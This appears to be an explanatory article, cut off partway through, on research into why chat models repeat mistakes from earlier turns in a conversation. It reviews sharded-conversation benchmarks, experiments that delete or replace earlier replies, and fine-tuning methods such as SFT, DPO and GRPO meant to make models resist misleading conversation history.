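# Training language models against misleading conversation history

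## How a conversation's earlier mistakes reach the next answer

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude writes each reply by reading the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and predicting how it should continue, one short piece of text (a token) at a time. If an earlier reply contains an error, or an assumption that nothing in the user's messages supports, the model often repeats it, even after the user has supplied facts that should have corrected it. A *misleading history* is a set of earlier turns that can distort the next answer in this way. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to make models resistant to misleading histories through fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training on a comparatively small set of new examples. In this work, the examples are conversations that already contain mistakes, and whether they teach a model to answer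 correctly anyway is an open question.

A model's earlier mistakes reach its next answer through the chat transcript. The model's weights, the numbers set by its training, do not change while it chats, and it keeps no separate record of what it wrote. The chat program adds each new message to the transcript and feeds the whole transcript back to the model every time the user writes. By the user's fifth message, four of the nine messages in the input are the model's own. Labels mark who wrote what, but a number that the model made up three turns ago is in the same input as a number that the user gave. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes this full rereading as the standard design, although coding tools such as Claude Code now trim or summarise transcripts that grow too long.

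Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. A user wants to know the total cost of John's physical therapy and explains over several messages that John hurt his back and had two-hour sessions twice a week for six weeks. Before the user gives a price, the model writes that if insurance covers 80 percent of the cost, John pays only 20 percent, though the user never mentions insurance. The user then gives the price, 125 dollars an hour, so the 24 hours of therapy cost 3,000 dollars. The model calculates this total correctly, but then multiplies it by 0.2 and answers 600.

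The model mentioned the cover with an "if" in its earlier reply, but treated it as a fact about John in the final one. The multiplication is right and the user's messages contain everything the task needs, so the whole error comes from one sentence the model itself wrote earlier in the conversation.

Ordinary conversations go wrong in the same way. In one that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a user first asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data in two dimensions, and later asks for a rival method, t-SNE, instead. The model carries over a setting from its UMAP code, which causes a bug in the new program. To estimate how common this is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for such carry-over in replies that GPT-5.2 wrote to 150 real conversations. It flagged 104 of 729 turns, or 14.3 percent, and at least one turn in 59 of the 150 conversations. These figures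 are rough because the researchers checked only some of the flagged turns by hand, and the count includes a few cases where the model copied a style of reasoning rather than a factual error.

Researchers use at least five names for much the same failure, which is triggered by a misleading conversation history. Chen and colleagues call it contextual inertia, and Huang and colleagues call it context pollution. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), which covers models that carry out tasks in many steps, uses the term conversational inertia. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call it self-contamination in *MAIGO*, and Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it self-anchored drift in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*. The emphasis varies a little, since Lin and colleagues mean assumptions that the model made before it had all the facts, while Huang and colleagues also count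 copied style.

### The test bed that the experiments share

Nearly all of the training experiments use or copy the benchmark from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). A revised version of the paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and won a Best Paper Award, according to the code's web page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

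The benchmark splits tasks with known answers into pieces called shards. GPT-4o proposes the splits and rewords each shard as something a user might type. The researchers then reviewed every task by hand, merging, reordering and editing the shards. In one task, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The first shard always states the goal, so the user begins by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more shards supply his opponent (his sister), his rate of work, his target and the melting. A model that answered before the user mentioned the melting would give three hours, which is reasonable given the facts so far. The correct answer is five hours, but the earlier answer is still in the transcript when that last fact arrives.

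Each task exists in three versions:

- The *full prompt* is the original task, complete in one message.
- The *concatenated prompt* lists all the shards as bullet points in one message, so the model has written nothing before it answers.
- The *sharded conversation* reveals at most one shard per user turn, and the model replies after each.

In the sharded conversation, another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It is given the whole task and picks the shard that best fits the assistant's last reply, so it usually answers clarifying questions. The model under test is not told that the task will come in pieces. A second component decides whether each reply attempts a solution, and a scoring program grades those that do. The conversation stops when an attempt is correct or the shards run out.

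Laban and colleagues ran fifteen models on six kinds of task, ten times per task and version, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every kind of task in the sharded conversation than with the full prompt, and the average fall was 39 percent. That is a share of the full-prompt score and not a number of points. The scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested, give an idea of the pattern:

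| Task (score out of 100) | Full prompt | Concatenated prompt | Sharded conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The concatenated prompt, which presents the pieces of the task together as a bullet list, is a control for rewording. Splitting a task also rewords it, which might lose a fact or make the question harder to follow. If this caused the drop in scores, models would also do poorly on the bullet list, but across the fifteen models the concatenated score averaged 95.1 percent of the full-prompt score. Three of the weaker models kept only 86 to 92 percent, so rewording explains part of their loss. The control can't show how much of the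 remaining loss comes from the facts arriving gradually and how much from the model's own replies accumulating between them, because a sharded conversation differs from the bullet list in both ways. Separating the two effects requires further experiments that remove or replace the replies.

The drop in scores is mostly a loss of consistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good and bad runs on the same task. In sharded conversations, good runs (90th percentile) scored about 16 percent lower than with full prompts, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A model that solves a problem on one run and fails it on the next still has the ability to solve it, and most of the training methods depend on that ability.

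The setting is artificial, and in some respects it favors the model. The simulated user never gives up or changes the subject, and by the end it has always supplied all the information the task needs. The model also gets credit for its best attempt in the conversation, whereas a single prompt allows only one attempt. Laban and colleagues conclude that they probably underestimate the problem in real use. That seems fair for tasks of this type, where every new fact changes the whole solution. But much real chat is not like that, and they did not test open-ended work such as creative writing.

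Laban and colleagues first measured this gap in models from 2025 or earlier. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) found the same gap on mathematics in five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which scored 31 to 37 percent lower in the sharded conversation than on the concatenated prompt. The problem clearly persists in newer systems. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 15.8 percent of a set of sharded coding tasks when it read the whole transcript, and 64.4 percent when a separate analysis step could discard the transcript and rebuild the input around what the user had asked for. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the size of that gap is not typical.

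### When the user is wrong first

A model could get through a sharded conversation by asking for the missing facts and holding back its answer until the end. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second test where waiting doesn't help, the *correction setting* (MT-Refine). The user's first message states the whole problem with wrong values in it, and later messages correct those values one at a time. GPT-4o produces the wrong values by changing the numbers in each piece of the task while keeping the words, units and logic the same.

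In this form, the user might first describe John's therapy as eight weeks of three sessions a week, three hours each, at 90 dollars an hour. The problem appears complete, so the model calculates a total of 6,480 dollars. The user then corrects one value per message, saying that it was six weeks, then that John went twice a week, and so on until all four are right. Each intermediate reply fits what the user has said so far but is out of date one message later. The user's false opening also stays in the transcript, so the misleading history here includes the user's words as well as the model's.

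Chen and colleagues compared models' accuracy in both settings with their accuracy on a single complete prompt. When a model had one try at the final answer, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on average in sharded conversations and by about 10 percent in the correction setting. When it had eight tries and needed only one success, the drops were under 7 percent and about 2 percent. The model is still likely to produce the correct solution in several tries, but the transcript has made a wrong one more likely on each try.

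Changing only digits keeps the setting simple, because each correction replaces one number and leaves the solution method unchanged. In a side test, Chen, Wu and Leskovec allowed slightly more varied corrections. Their simulated user says that a pair of shoes costs 250 dollars and later corrects the price to 320, or says "triple" and later corrects it to "double". *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* has users revise what they want as well as the facts they give.

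### What each training method does with a bad conversation

Deleting the model's earlier replies before it answers would be simpler than retraining it, but this works only when the user's messages contain the whole task. If the user writes "add a column to that query" and the query appears only in a deleted reply, the model no longer has the query it needs to change. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* discusses this problem at length. Warning the model doesn't help much either. When Laban and colleagues told models in advance that the task would probably arrive in pieces, scores rose by about 1 percent. These limitations are why researchers are interested in training models to read the whole transcript without being misled by it.

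Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs the therapy conversation with a target answer, here a correct solution that ends in 3,000 dollars. The conversation runs up to the point where the user gives the price and still contains the invented insurance. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the solution. It does not use the 600-dollar answer, so the model gets no example of what to avoid.

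Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Chen and colleagues use the correct solution as the chosen answer and the model's own wrong reply as the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model. A model's own wrong answer can be a poor negative example, however, even though DPO seems well suited to this task.

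Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that needs no target text. The model writes several answers to the same conversation (eight in Chen and colleagues' runs), and each is scored. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight reach 3,000 dollars, the model shifts towards those two. If all eight answers are 600 dollars and only correctness is scored, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

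The score usually comes from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether a final answer is correct. To save money during training, Chen and colleagues used a crude one that accepted any mathematics reply whose last four numbers included the right answer. The 600-dollar reply would pass, because its last four numbers are 0.2, 3,000, 600 and 600. They report that models trained this way still learned to give the correct final answer. For the evaluation, they used GPT-4o-mini to extract each reply's final answer.

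Self-distillation uses one model in two roles. The teacher is given a clean version of the task, such as the full prompt, and the student is given the conversation with the mistake in it. At every position in an answer, both assign a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Suppose the answer has reached a total of 3,000 dollars and the student is about to include the insurance. The teacher's prompt contains no insurance, so the teacher gives that continuation a very low probability, and training corrects the student at the exact point where it goes wrong. The method needs no verifier or stronger model, but it can only teach the student what the model already does well when the prompt is clean.

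Several of these papers describe their training as *on-policy*, meaning it uses text the model has just produced rather than a fixed collection. A fixed collection cannot reflect how the model's mistakes change as it learns. The papers differ on whether the term applies to the earlier replies in a conversation, the final answer or both. Lin and colleagues have the model write new final answers to stored conversations. Chen and colleagues do the same, using conversations written by a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for all the models they trained. Chen, Wu and Leskovec have the student write new earlier replies, but the final answer comes from the teacher. Only Zheng and colleagues have the student write both anew.

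## Testing whether the earlier replies are to blame

Training on conversations that contain mistakes makes sense only if those mistakes cause the later wrong answers. The comparison between sharded conversations and bullet lists didn't settle this, so several groups have run a more direct test. They take a finished conversation, keep the user's messages word for word, change or remove the model's earlier replies, and have the same model write its final answer again. If the new answers are better on average, the original replies were making the final answers worse.

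### Deleting every earlier reply

Zheng and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test to check the premise behind MAIGO, their self-distillation method. They replayed an untrained model's sharded conversations twice, once with its earlier replies and once without them. The tasks were function calls, database queries, school-level word problems (GSM8K), and Python exercises (HumanEval).

| Accuracy (percent) | Replies kept | Replies deleted | Full prompt |
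|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 16.75 | 54.45 | 82.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.20 | 78.01 | 89.1 |
| Database queries | 38.18 | 43.22 | 61.2 |
| Python code (HumanEval) | 74.39 | 79.88 | 84.8 |

The last column comes from a separate evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the study's main model. That evaluation used slightly different scoring, so the column is only a rough guide to how much performance there was to recover. Measured against it, deletion closes a little over half of the gap on function calls, mathematics and code, but only about a fifth on database queries. The code gain amounts to nine exercises out of 164 and could be luck. The other three gains are statistically significant.

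Function calls probably gain the most because a model that writes a call too early has to guess its arguments. The half-finished call is then still in the transcript when the user supplies the real values. Deletion still leaves function calls far below the full-prompt score, and Zheng and colleagues say that the earlier replies don't explain every failure. Huang and colleagues also saw a partial recovery when they blanked out the replies in 103 sharded GSM8K problems. In one of the conversations that recovered, the model had earlier concluded in its own replies that the problem was impossible, and had kept to that conclusion for several rounds.

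One weakness of these replays is that the simulated user's messages respond to replies that are no longer there. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the user's messages in advance. Its tasks are questions about short videos, such as which object the user is thinking of. The user gives one clue per message, in a set order and wording, whatever the model replies. The model has 24 frames of the video in its input throughout.

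Eighteen models kept an average of 97.0 percent of their full-prompt accuracy when given the clues as a list, and 75.2 percent when given them one at a time. Suresh and colleagues deleted the earlier replies for six of the models, and accuracy rose in all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. For the four models with a full-prompt score on the same questions, the deletion recovered roughly a quarter to four fifths of the loss. Repeating the whole question in the last message also helped all six models, by 1.6 to 11.7 points, even with the old replies in place. Some of the loss therefore comes from scattering the clues over several messages.

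The researchers also used the videos to measure what the models' answers depended on. They greyed out the frames that showed the relevant events and compared the drop in score with the drop from greying out the same number of other frames. With the full prompt, greying out the relevant frames lowered the score by 15.0 points more, averaged over seven models. The difference was only 5.7 points in the sharded conversation, and it rose back to 13.7 when the earlier replies were deleted. The video was always in the input, but the models used it much less when their own earlier replies were there too.

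### Ruling out length and luck

Deleting replies could raise scores for two other reasons. It shortens the input, and models tend to do worse on long inputs. Rerunning the final answer also gives the model another attempt at a question it may have failed by chance.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the six kinds of task from Laban and colleagues' benchmark and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced each reply before the final answer with the word "Acknowledged", which removes the content of the replies but keeps the turns of the conversation.

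Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale of 0 to 1. This is a much smaller gain than most of those above, and results varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls but fell by 0.133 on code. Four of the five models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. On tasks graded as either right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9 percent) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7 percent) into failures.

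Some of the damage may come from the placeholder itself. Suresh and colleagues tried a similar edit with the word "Noted." and improved four of six models. But one model, Kimi-VL-A3B, copied the placeholder as its final answer to 2,126 of 3,218 questions, and its accuracy fell from 20.8 to 7.9 percent. The loss on code could also come from removing early drafts, which often contain work that the final program needs.

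To check the effect of length, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until the filler had as many words as the reply it replaced. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so a shorter history doesn't explain the gain. The control is imperfect because it matches words, not tokens, and a long run of one repeated word is unusual input for a model. But the two results are so close that any effect of length must be small.

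To check whether luck explained the improvement, the researchers took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and reran the final answer with nothing changed. Emptying the history scored 0.358 higher than this plain rerun. The gain is so large because the researchers picked conversations that had already gone wrong, and it was measured on only one model, but a second attempt alone clearly doesn't produce it.

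*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and planted errors in the history. In its task, the model keeps a running total. Each message names a word, and the model looks up that word's number in a list and adds it to the total. The researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves, made a chosen share of the totals wrong, and measured accuracy at a fixed later turn.

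Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length has some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant to this. The model was scored only on whether it correctly updated the previous total, so it lost no marks for continuing from a wrong one. A history full of mistakes therefore made the model more likely to make new ones, whereas in the physical therapy example it repeats one particular false assumption.

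### Editing one reply at a time

Emptying the whole history doesn't show which reply lowered the score. Li and colleagues therefore selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full prompt. They replaced one earlier reply at a time and had the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. In 48.4 percent of the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong scoring, at least one replacement turned the failure into a success.

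These percentages probably overstate how much single replies matter. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and one success was enough to count, even if it happened by chance. Chance affected the results because the models' output varied even at a setting meant to make it repeatable. When the researchers reran the strongest edit from each of 60 conversations twice, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

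The average effect is a better guide. Replacing one reply raised the score by an average of 0.085 compared with an unedited rerun of the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations. Of the 219 edits, 57 raised the score, 35 lowered it and 127 left it unchanged.

Harmful replies are hard to identify in advance. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it (a correlation of -0.005). In Qwen3-14B, the researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. Replies whose removal helped did not receive noticeably more attention than those whose removal changed nothing. A training method therefore can't rely on a simple rule such as "ignore the latest reply". Ignoring all earlier replies would also do harm, since some successes depended on them.

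### Tracing failures without editing them

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of failures by having GPT-4o read conversations that ended in a wrong answer. GPT-4o assigned each one to one of three causes:

- *Misleading context:* an earlier reply seemed correct but was misleading once the user added more information.
- *Propagated error:* an earlier reply was wrong, and the final answer inherited the mistake.
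- *Local reasoning failure:* the earlier replies were mostly good, and the model made a new mistake at the end.

GPT-4o, acting as the judge, attributed 70 to 90 percent of the failures to earlier replies, which covers the first two causes on the list. This is much weaker evidence than editing those replies and checking whether the final answer changes, because the judge has no record of what the model would have answered without the errors in them. In a sharded conversation the model replies before it has all the facts, so a judge can nearly always find something wrong in an earlier reply, whether or not it caused the wrong final answer. Chen and colleagues also kept only tasks that the model solved more than 70 percent of the time from a single complete prompt. This sensibly excludes tasks that are too hard for the model, but it also removes many cases where the model would have got the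 final answer wrong regardless of its earlier replies.

The edits by Li and colleagues give a rough check on the 90 percent figure. Emptying the history fixed about half of the failures, and simply rerunning the tasks might have fixed some of those too. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues included tasks that the models fail even with the full prompt, and because a placeholder can itself do harm. Still, the true share could well be closer to half than to 90 percent.

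GPT-4o also scored how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the reply before it. The similarity was usually high, and about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. The pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that models build on their previous reply whether or not it is good, which Chen and colleagues call contextual inertia.

Their comparison of one try with eight doesn't need a judge to assign blame. The drop for sharded conversations shrank from over 20 percent with one try to under 7 percent with eight. If the conversation had destroyed the model's ability to solve a fifth of the tasks, all eight tries at those tasks would have failed, and the eight-try score would also have dropped by about a fifth.

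Now suppose that the conversation lowers the chance of success on every task from 80 to 60 percent. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is above 99.9 percent in both cases, so the eight-try score barely changes. The results are much closer to this second pattern, which helps reinforcement learning because it needs some correct answers to reward.

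However, a steady eight-try score doesn't mean that the damage is minor, because the formula makes even a large loss of reliability look small. The comparison also can't identify the cause, since facts scattered over several messages could lower the chance of success just as a bad reply could. If the eight tries were separate runs of the whole conversation, some of the successes may come from runs in which the model happened to write better earlier replies.

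### Earlier replies in real chats

The sharded benchmark is close to a best case for deleting the model's earlier replies, because the user's messages contain the whole task. Huang and colleagues tested how much removing earlier replies affects models' answers in real conversations. They took 350 conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of chats, and had four models answer the users' messages again with different parts of the history removed. GPT-5 then compared each new answer with the same model's answer given the full history. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgments and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74.

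After the opening message, 36.4 percent of user turns were self-contained, meaning a model could answer them from the current message alone. Another 30.5 percent gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, such as asking for Python instead of Java. The remaining 33.1 percent referred back to the conversation without such detail, as in "Reflect on your response."

Models often did as well with only the most recent exchange, or with a one-sentence summary of each reply, as with the full history. Blanking out all the model's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly. Deleting the user's earlier messages as well made the answers substantially worse. Without the replies, quality fell most on follow-up requests, where GPT-5.2's answers won only about 30 percent of the comparisons.

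Harmful carry-over was less common than these dependencies, appearing in about 14 percent of GPT-5.2's turns. Huang and colleagues took 96 of the flagged turns, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated Wikipedia text or code of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. In one case it treated the filler as its own work and apologised that its earlier replies had been "unrelated garbage text". The judge flagged none of the new answers. This result was partly guaranteed by the test's design, because a model can't repeat an invented fact that is no longer in the transcript, but it does show that length alone doesn't produce the same errors.

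### Recent frontier models

Newer models still have the problem, though its size varies a lot. In the video experiments by Suresh and colleagues, receiving clues one at a time instead of as a list cost OpenAI's o3 6.3 percent of its full-prompt score, the smallest loss among the 18 models. The loss was 8.0 percent for Grok-4.3 and 19.0 percent for GPT-5.4, about the same as the older GPT-4.1's 19.1 percent. Long reasoning before the answer may explain the difference, because the researchers let o3 and Grok-4.3 write up to 16,384 tokens per reply but capped the other models at 1,000.

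Sinha and colleagues found something similar with planted errors. Models that reason at length before they answer, usually called thinking models, were not affected by wrong totals in the history. This doesn't necessarily contradict the analysis by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4o traced more than 70 percent of the failures of o3 and GPT-5-mini to earlier replies. That figure is a share of failures, not a failure rate, so o3 could fail rarely even if its earlier replies caused most of its failures. The tasks also differ. A thinking model can redo a simple addition from the list in its context, but an unsupported assumption about what the user wants may be harder to notice.

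Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the newest models in any of these editing experiments. None of the experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Luna scored 13.7 points lower in sharded conversations than with the full prompt, and Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 points lower. Both did better on average when their earlier replies were emptied. A stronger model doesn't necessarily lose fewer points, since Grok 4.5 had the highest full-prompt score of the five models but not the smallest drop.

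*Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve spatial reasoning problems with and without two wrong answers in the earlier turns. For GPT-4.1, the two success rates were almost unrelated across problems (a correlation of 0.13), so its usual success rate on a problem did little to predict its success after the wrong answers. The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), which tended to remain better at the problems they normally solved reliably.

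Claude Opus 4.8 also does worse as a conversation goes on. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, it completed 74.7 percent of opening requests and 68.6 percent of second follow-ups, while GPT-5.4-mini started lower and fell by only 2.1 points. The test can't show that the earlier replies caused these drops, because the follow-ups are different requests from the opening ones. The model that scores the work also isn't given the tool results from earlier requests, so it can't always identify the source of a reused fact.

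## Fine-tuning on a bad history with a corrected answer

The most direct way to train a model not to follow its earlier mistakes is to leave them in the transcript, add a correct final answer and fine-tune the model on the result. Chen and colleagues did this with SFT and DPO as baselines for their own reinforcement learning method. On mathematics, SFT improved accuracy in all four models when the user only added facts, but lowered it in three when the user corrected facts. DPO lowered accuracy in all four models when the user corrected facts, by 1.3 to 21.7 points.

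### From a word problem to a training pair

The training data starts as 800 math word problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o splits each problem into at most ten pieces and rewords them as user messages, much as in the benchmark by Laban and colleagues. The most important facts come first.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, then replies to these messages one by one, both in sharded conversations and in the correction setting. The researchers plant no errors in its replies, but anything it gets wrong or makes up stays in the history, which ends with the user's last message.

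A history is useful for this training only if it does harm, and only if the model could have solved the problem without it. Chen and colleagues therefore test each history on the model they are about to train. They merge the user's correct facts into a full prompt and keep the history only if

P(correct answer | full prompt) > P(correct answer | history).

Suppose a model gets the physical therapy question right seven times out of eight from the full prompt, but only twice out of eight after the conversation containing the invented insurance. The filter keeps that history. It drops a problem the model always fails, because the model produces no correct answer to use as a target. It also drops a conversation the model handles as well as the full prompt, because the history hasn't lowered its accuracy.

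The filter is fairly loose. It sets no minimum for either rate, so a problem that the model solves three times out of eight from the full prompt and twice out of eight from the conversation would pass. A problem can also pass by chance. If a model solves a problem 80 percent of the time either way, and the researchers sample eight answers to each input, the full prompt will score higher about 37 percent of the time. Some of the histories that passed may therefore be harmless, which would weaken the training without making any of the target answers wrong.

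Chen and colleagues kept 500 histories for each of three Qwen models, 400 from sharded conversations and 100 from the correction setting. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they kept 400 from sharded conversations and 200 from the correction setting. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct generated the histories for all four models, so only that model trained on its own mistakes.

To make an SFT example, the researchers attach a correct answer to the full prompt to the end of the bad history. For DPO, they add the model's original wrong answer as the rejected one. The therapy conversation would give this pair:

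- *Input:* the user's five messages and the model's four replies, including the sentence in which insurance covers 80 percent of the cost.
- *Chosen answer:* six weeks with two sessions a week, at two hours each, come to 24 hours, and 24 × 125 is 3,000 dollars.
- *Rejected answer:* the therapy takes 24 hours and costs 3,000 dollars, but insurance covers 80 percent, so John pays 0.2 × 3,000, or 600 dollars.

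The chosen answer doesn't mention insurance, because the model that wrote it saw only the full prompt. The training therefore shows a good answer where the model would normally write a bad one, but never shows a model acknowledging and retracting a mistake. The model has to learn from many such examples what to do with its earlier replies.

A correction history gives a similar pair. In the version of the therapy problem that opens with wrong numbers, the user corrects everything but the price, after which the model's running total should be 24 × 90, or 2,160 dollars. The last message raises the price to 125 dollars. The chosen answer is again 3,000 dollars, while the rejected one might be 4,500 dollars, based on the outdated three sessions a week. The two answers would then follow the same method and differ only in one number and the results that depend on it.

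*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents how an open model was built, describes multi-turn preference pairs of the same form. The two conversations are identical up to the last reply, so only that reply can make one better than the other. The Olmo 3 team also limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens, because models otherwise tend to learn to write longer answers. Chen and colleagues mention no such limit. An answer to a single clean prompt may well differ in length and style from an answer at the end of a long chat, and DPO can train the model on those differences as well as on correctness.

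### SFT and DPO scores on mathematics

For SFT, Chen and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training update) of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 32 examples. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out examples. For DPO, they used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, batches of 16 and a single epoch. They tested the models on the mathematics tasks from the benchmark by Laban and colleagues, running each task eight times.

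| Accuracy on mathematics (percent) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded, untrained | 49.3 | 63.8 | 77.2 | 47.0 |
| Sharded, after SFT | 54.6 | 74.0 | 82.6 | 56.8 |
| Sharded, after DPO | 54.6 | 63.3 | 78.4 | 55.9 |
| Correction, untrained | 60.3 | 66.9 | 81.4 | 58.5 |
| Correction, after SFT | 53.3 | 69.4 | 80.9 | 51.9 |
| Correction, after DPO | 56.8 | 52.2 | 80.1 | 36.8 |

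In sharded conversations, SFT raised accuracy by 5.3 to 10.2 points. DPO raised it for three of the four models, though by only 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B, and lowered it by half a point for Qwen2.5-7B. DPO did no better than SFT on any model, even though it used the same correct answers and paired each with a wrong one.

Results were much worse in the correction setting. After DPO, Llama lost more than a third of the correct answers it used to give, and Qwen2.5-7B lost over a fifth. After SFT, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama each dropped about seven points, and Qwen3-4B barely changed. Only Qwen2.5-7B improved with SFT, by 2.5 points.

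In the table, Qwen2.5-3B has the same sharded mathematics score after SFT as after DPO, and the same code score. Two separately trained models could tie twice by coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely. If the DPO scores are wrong, the only remaining evidence that DPO helps in sharded conversations is the Llama result and a very small gain for Qwen3-4B. The correction scores for the two methods differ, so this possible error doesn't affect the main result.

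Chen and colleagues give one score per model and method, without a margin of error. Lin and colleagues tested on 103 mathematics problems from the same benchmark, with ten runs each, and their 95 percent confidence interval for a gain of 16.6 points ran from 6.8 to 26.2. If Chen and colleagues' scores are similarly uncertain, DPO's losses of 14.7 and 21.7 points are too large to be explained by the choice of test problems, but its losses of 1.3 and 3.5 points could be due to chance. SFT's losses of about seven points fall in between. All four models got worse after DPO, which is slight further evidence that DPO lowers scores. This would happen by chance one time in 16 if the models were independent, and more often in practice because they share test problems and training questions.

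DPO badly damaged two models in the correction setting and didn't help the other two, even though its training data included the correct answer to every problem.

The small number of correction histories doesn't explain the loss well. Corrections made up a third of Llama's training data and only a fifth of the Qwen models', yet Llama lost the most. Plain GRPO used the same histories and raised accuracy in the correction setting for all four models, so models can learn from this data.

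The mix of histories might still explain some of SFT's losses. Most of the training examples were sharded conversations, in which every number the user gives belongs in the answer. A model could learn from them to give everything the user has said priority over its own earlier replies. This would help in the therapy example, where the model made up the insurance, but hurt when the user's opening message is full of wrong numbers. Chen and colleagues did not test this, though training one model only on corrections would have been a fairly easy way to do so.

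### SFT with more data

Two other groups ran SFT as a baseline for their own methods, with about twelve times as many examples, but neither tried DPO. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 sharded conversations it had generated. Zheng and colleagues trained two of the models that Chen and colleagues used on 6,400 sharded problems and averaged the results over four training runs.

| Study | Model | Training examples | Sharded mathematics, untrained | After SFT |
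|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 500 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 63.8 | 74.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 6,400 | 59.9 | 56.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 6,400 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 6,000 | 65.9 | 65.9 |

The untrained scores differ between the studies because the simulated users and scoring rules differ, so only the changes are comparable. The gains that Chen and colleagues found mostly disappear in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B's gain falls from 10.2 points to 1.6, and Qwen2.5-3B's gain of 5.3 points becomes a loss of 3.4. Zheng and colleagues' figures are probably more precise because they tested on 1,319 problems.

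The target answers may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues used correct answers to the full prompt, while Lin and colleagues used the reference solutions that come with the dataset. Training on those solutions also teaches the model their wording, and an unfamiliar way of setting out a calculation can make it less accurate. The choice of conversations could matter too. Lin and colleagues kept conversations in which the user had revealed every fact, whether or not the conversation had misled the model, so many of their examples may have had nothing to correct. The groups also used different learning rates, so these results can't show which difference was responsible.

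Lin and colleagues' SFT model improved on full prompts, from 90.2 to 93.3 percent, while its sharded score did not change. The gain was about three problems out of 103, so it could be luck. But it raises the possibility that SFT on these conversations mainly gives a model more practice at word problems, which could also explain the gains in Chen and colleagues' experiment. To rule this out, researchers would have to train a second model on the same correct answers attached to clean full prompts. If that model improved just as much in sharded conversations, including the mistakes in the training history would have made no difference. None of the three groups reports such a comparison for SFT.

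### How much depends on the DPO settings

The evidence against DPO comes from a single recipe, and DPO is sensitive to its settings. For one pair, its loss is

−log σ(β × *m*),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* starts at zero and measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. A larger margin means a smaller loss. The setting β determines how quickly a growing margin satisfies the loss, and so how far the model tends to move from where it started.

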